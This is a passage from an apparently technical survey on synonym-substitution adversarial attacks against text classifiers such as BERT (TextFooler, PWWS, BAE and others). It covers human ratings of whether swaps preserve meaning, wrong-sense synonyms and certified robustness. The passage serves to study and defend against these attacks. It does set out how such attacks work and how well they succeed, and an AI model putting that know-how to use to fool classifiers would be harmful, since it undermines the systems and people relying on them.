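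| Attack | Source of substitutes | Average score, words alone | Average score, in context | Swaps scoring above 5 in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted vectors | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | BERT | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | BERT | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

BAE scored worst even though it requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.936, compared with 0.2 for BERT-Attack. Its substitutes fit the sentence but can still differ in meaning from the words they replace.

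More recent attacks still change the meaning of sentences. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports a manual evaluation in which only 7% of the attack's outputs preserved the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. BeamAttack deletes words and takes replacements from a masked language model, so these figures provide little evidence about synonym lists. Almost all the rated texts had also fooled an adversarially trained classifier, which may have led the search to make more drastic changes.

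### Wrong senses on the lists

PWWS's score fell by more than a point when raters saw its swaps in context, probably because many words have several senses. In "I highly recommend it", the verb means to express a good opinion, and WordNet's only synonym for that sense is "commend". WordNet lists "urge" and "advocate" under a different sense of "recommend", so an attack that pools synonyms from different senses can produce "I highly urge it".

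Anchoring doesn't exclude such a swap, because "urge" is on the original word's list. A chain would take two steps to shift the meaning, from "commend" to "recommend" to "urge", but one substitution is enough when the original word has both senses.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, measured how common this is in news stories. They used software to identify the sense of each original word, then compared the substitutes with WordNet. For PWWS, they classified 26,600 swaps from 4,140 successful attacks. For the other three methods, they examined the 30 candidates each method proposes for a word. The percentages for those three are calculated from the average counts.

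| Method | Synonym in the right sense | Synonym in another sense | Antonym | Another form of the same word | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet (swaps made by PWWS) | 20.2% | 75.4% | not counted | 3.8% | – |
| Counter-fitted vectors | 0.7% | 3.4% | 0% | 5.2% | 90.7% |
| BERT, with the word hidden | 0.3% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 96.4% |
| BERT, with the word visible | 0.5% | 1.9% | 0.3% | 4.0% | 93.3% |

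In a story about a poisoned politician, PWWS replaced "blood" with "lineage" in the phrase "a scientist who analyzed his blood". The counter-fitted list for "team" included "appliance" and "computer". In a headline about setting a launch date, the list for "sets" included "gambling" and "toys".

These categories come from a dictionary, not human ratings, and they are strict. "Group" was also among the candidates for "team", and many readers would accept it, but WordNet doesn't list the two as synonyms. The count of zero antonyms may be too low, since it includes only pairs that WordNet lists. In one of Morris and colleagues' examples, TextFooler, which draws on the same vectors, changed "beautifully articulated portrayals" to "terribly jointed portrayals".

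Certified methods usually take shorter lists of at most eight neighbours from the counter-fitted vectors, which should help, but perhaps not much. The average list of 30 contained 2.8 words that were synonyms of the original word in some sense or forms of it. Even if all of those were among the nearest eight, about five of the eight would be neither.

A stricter similarity limit doesn't keep out wrong-sense substitutes either. Chiang and Lee tested how well word similarity separates right-sense synonyms from other substitutes, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Word similarity scored 0.98 against antonyms but only 0.63 against synonyms in the wrong sense. It scored 0.43 against other forms of the same word, because those forms tend to be closer to the original than right-sense synonyms are. Tightening the limit therefore favours swaps such as "market" to "marketed". Morris and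 colleagues' grammar checker was supposed to catch these, but when Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.4 verbs per text into the wrong form, it reported only about one error.

### From attacked texts to certified sets

These ratings mostly cover texts that fooled a classifier, which may preserve meaning less well than the average member of a certified set. A reasonably good classifier changes its prediction when the meaning changes, so a search for texts that change the prediction will also find texts whose meaning has changed.

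Attacks also stop as soon as the label changes, so their outputs keep most of the original words. In a product set with 45 replaceable words and four alternatives for each, a sentence drawn at random has 36 of the 45 words replaced on average. None of the studies described here asked anyone to read sentences like that. The rated texts are closer to the sentences allowed under a count budget of two, although most of those sentences use the whole budget (15,840 of the 16,021 change exactly two words).

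A single sentence whose correct label has changed is enough to block a certificate, so the worst sentence in a perturbation set matters more than the typical one. The sentences an attack produces are therefore fair evidence, though a biased sample, if the attack used the substitution lists that the certificate covers. Most of the attacks whose sentences people rated used wider or different lists.

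In the word-pair survey, which gives a more direct comparison, people accepted swaps with a similarity of about 0.9 or higher. Morris and colleagues put the genetic attack's limit at 0.75, and Jia and colleagues based their certified lists on that attack. (The attack's 2018 limit was a distance of 0.5, which equals a cosine of 0.75 if the distance is squared and about 0.88 if it isn't.) SAFER's limit is 0.8, on vectors with some further processing. All of these limits are below 0.9, so the lists can include words that the average rater would reject. But Hauser and colleagues found that raising the limit also excludes swaps that people accept at lower similarities.

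In *Double Perturbation*, Zhang and colleagues asked three people to judge the sentiment of 100 original test sentences before and after one word was replaced with a substitute from Jia and colleagues' lists. The sentiment stayed the same in 85% of the sentences. On the other 15%, a classifier that agreed with the raters on both versions could not be certified unless a filter removed the substitute.

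The true share may be smaller than 15%, because people don't always label the same sentence consistently and some of the changes must be noise. Zhang and colleagues also picked swaps likely to change the classifier's prediction, so these cases are harder than typical ones. But a certificate has to cover the hard cases too, and a single swap was enough to change the meaning in some of them.

### Fifteen swaps at once

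In the review where "The creature looked very cheesy" became "The creature seemed supremely dorky", three of the five words changed, and 12 more changed elsewhere in the review. Replacing "looked" with "seemed" is harmless, and "supremely" is a little too strong for "very", but "dorky" changes the complaint from a cheap-looking monster to an awkward one. The review's meaning has drifted somewhat, even though every new word came from the list of substitutes for the original word it replaced.

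Suppose readers would accept each swap with a probability of 0.95, whatever happens to the other words. The probability that all 15 are acceptable is then

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46.

The probability that all the changes are acceptable falls to 0.16 for the 36 changes in the typical member of the earlier product set. For 15 swaps to have a 95% chance of all being acceptable, each would need a 0.997 probability of being acceptable.

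Hauser and colleagues made the same kind of calculation with measured rates. For TextFooler, 24% of swaps scored above 5, so two swaps would both pass 6% of the time and three would all pass 1.4% of the time. Averaging over the number of words the attacks changed, they estimated that about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks and about 1% of BAE's consisted entirely of acceptable swaps. Their claim that 96% to 99% of the attacks don't preserve meaning comes from these estimates.

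Swaps aren't independent, however. The more bad swaps cluster in a few difficult reviews, the more reviews have none. When each of 15 swaps passes 95% of the time, the probability that all of them pass can be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.95, depending on how much the failures overlap.

Judging each swap alone does not show whether the finished text is acceptable. A long review may still be acceptable after several bad swaps because it repeats its opinion in other words. But 15 swaps that each weaken the praise slightly could all pass and still leave a lukewarm review. Swaps can also make each other worse, as when "a dream cast" became "a dreaming casting".

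Hauser and colleagues think their estimate is, if anything, too generous. They assume people are less likely to accept a sentence with several changes, even when each change is fine on its own. They also note that three of the four attacks choose the last swap to keep the sentence as similar as possible to the original, so the last swap tends to be milder than the others.

Zhang and colleagues' ratings offer some support for the idea that one change affects the next. Swapping in a listed synonym preserved sentiment in 85% of the original sentences but only 71% of the neighbouring sentences, where typically one or two other words had already changed. Clumsy wording probably doesn't explain the drop, because the neighbours read almost as naturally as the originals, scoring 3.63 out of 5 against 3.87. But Zhang and colleagues chose neighbours where the swap changed the classifier's answer, and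 the earlier changes weren't synonyms, so the result is at most suggestive for perturbation sets built entirely from synonym lists.

### Why a limit on the whole sentence doesn't fit

The obvious remedy for drift across positions is to limit the change in the sentence as a whole. Let sim(x, x′) measure how similar an altered sentence is to the original, and keep only the members of the product set P(x) that reach a threshold τ:

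B(x) = {x′ in P(x) : sim(x, x′) ≥ τ}.

If the measure matched human judgement, no combination of swaps could drift further than τ allows. But whether a word is permitted now depends on the other words, so the perturbation set is no longer a product of per-word sets.

In the running example, a limit on the total change might keep six of the nine sentences and exclude "the movie was decent", "the picture was fine" and "the picture was decent". Every noun and every adjective still appears in at least one of the six, so the interval box doesn't change. Its lower bound is still 0.5, the score of the excluded sentence "the picture was decent", although the lowest score among the six is 0.6. SAFER has a similar difficulty because it picks the most damaging substitute at each position separately, which it can't do if a large change at one position uses up the allowance for the rest.

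A certificate for the whole product set also holds for the smaller set, which is contained in the product set, but the sentence limit doesn't make the certificate any easier to obtain.

Xu and colleagues' method of counting changes could get around this obstacle if the total change were a sum of fixed amounts, one for each swap. The method could then add up those amounts instead. The budgets based on synonym ranks or vector distance are sums of this kind. But the attacks measure sentence similarity with a neural network, whose output doesn't split into a fixed amount for each word, so a certifier would have to bound the similarity network and the classifier together.

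Checking substitutions against the original sentence would also need a better similarity network. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words in news stories and measured the similarity to the original text with the Universal Sentence Encoder, which several attacks use. Antonyms scored about as well as synonyms. Even with random common words as replacements, the similarity stayed above roughly 0.80, while attacks often set their minimum around 0.85 or lower.

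According to Chiang and Lee, BAE compares each sentence with the version before the latest swap, though TextAttack's recipe for BAE uses the original. A minimum similarity of 0.936 lets the sentence's vector turn by about 21 degrees per swap. Three swaps could turn it by 62 degrees, reducing its similarity to the original to 0.47. Comparing with the previous version can therefore let a sentence drift step by step from the original, even if each word is replaced only once.

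Morris and colleagues removed their limits one at a time and reported attack success rates, which give an idea of how much a product set loses without a sentence limit.

| Limits in force | IMDB | Yelp | MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word similarity, sentence similarity and grammar | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Word similarity and grammar | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| Sentence similarity and grammar | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% |

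Most of the reduction in successful attacks comes from the word limit, which a product set can adopt by using shorter substitution lists. On IMDB, however, the sentence limit lowers the attack success rate by another 31 percentage points, and a product set has to include the sentences it rules out. Shortening the lists seems the better option for now.

### Is keeping the label enough?

A defender of these certificates can reply that substitutions need to preserve only a sentence's correct label, not its meaning, and that Jia and colleagues aimed only for this. The sentence about the "supremely dorky" creature is still a complaint, so a sentiment classifier should still call it negative.

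The label is the right thing to check, and a substitution that preserves meaning can still change it. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates modern from early modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

Dyrmishi and colleagues tested label preservation directly. They attacked sentiment classifiers on three datasets and had 378 people label the results without seeing the originals. Over all nine attacks, people chose the original label for 71.9% of the altered texts, compared with 88.8% of unaltered ones. The attacks differed widely:

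| Texts | Source of substitutes | Original label chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | – | 88.8% |
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted vectors | 85.9% |
| Faster genetic attack | Jia and colleagues' version | 84.2% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | BERT | 71.1% |
| PSO | HowNet | 63.5% |
| BAE | BERT | 55.4% |
| Clare | A masked language model | 55.4% |

The IGA and Kuleshov attacks scored 87.5% and 86.8%. Neither score differed significantly from that of unaltered text, nor did the scores of the first two attacks in the table.

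The defence holds up better for sentiment than the ratings of meaning would suggest. Hauser and colleagues estimate that only about 4% of TextFooler's outputs consist entirely of acceptable swaps, yet readers gave 86% of its outputs the original label. The datasets differ, but not by enough to explain the gap. Readers can evidently still tell that a review is negative after many of its words have been replaced with unacceptable ones.

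The result for the faster genetic attack is the most relevant to certification, because that attack follows Jia and colleagues' anchored rules. It is based on roughly 210 judgements and is consistent with a true loss of anywhere from zero to about ten points. The attacked texts also contain far fewer changes than most texts in the product set.

Other substitution lists do much worse. The drop for PWWS suggests that substituting a word in the wrong sense can change a sentence's label as well as its nuance. The "certified robust accuracy" that Bouri and Saoud reported is based on the PSO attack. Readers disagreed with the original label on more than a third of PSO's successful outputs, so some of the errors it exposes may be correct answers for the changed text.

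This evidence from sentiment tasks doesn't carry over to deciding whether one sentence implies another, or to fact-checking, where changing one name or number can make a claim false.

Even for sentiment, an average is too weak to support a certificate, which needs the correct label to stay the same for every variant. If only one in a billion variants of the median IMDB review changed its correct label, there would be 10²² such variants, and a certificate for the product set would guarantee the wrong answer on all of them. A single substitution may be enough to change the label. In an example from Morris and colleagues' appendix, a negative review calls a film "always watchable yet hardly memorable". TextFooler replaced "hardly" with "just", and BERT changed its answer to positive, as a careful reader might.
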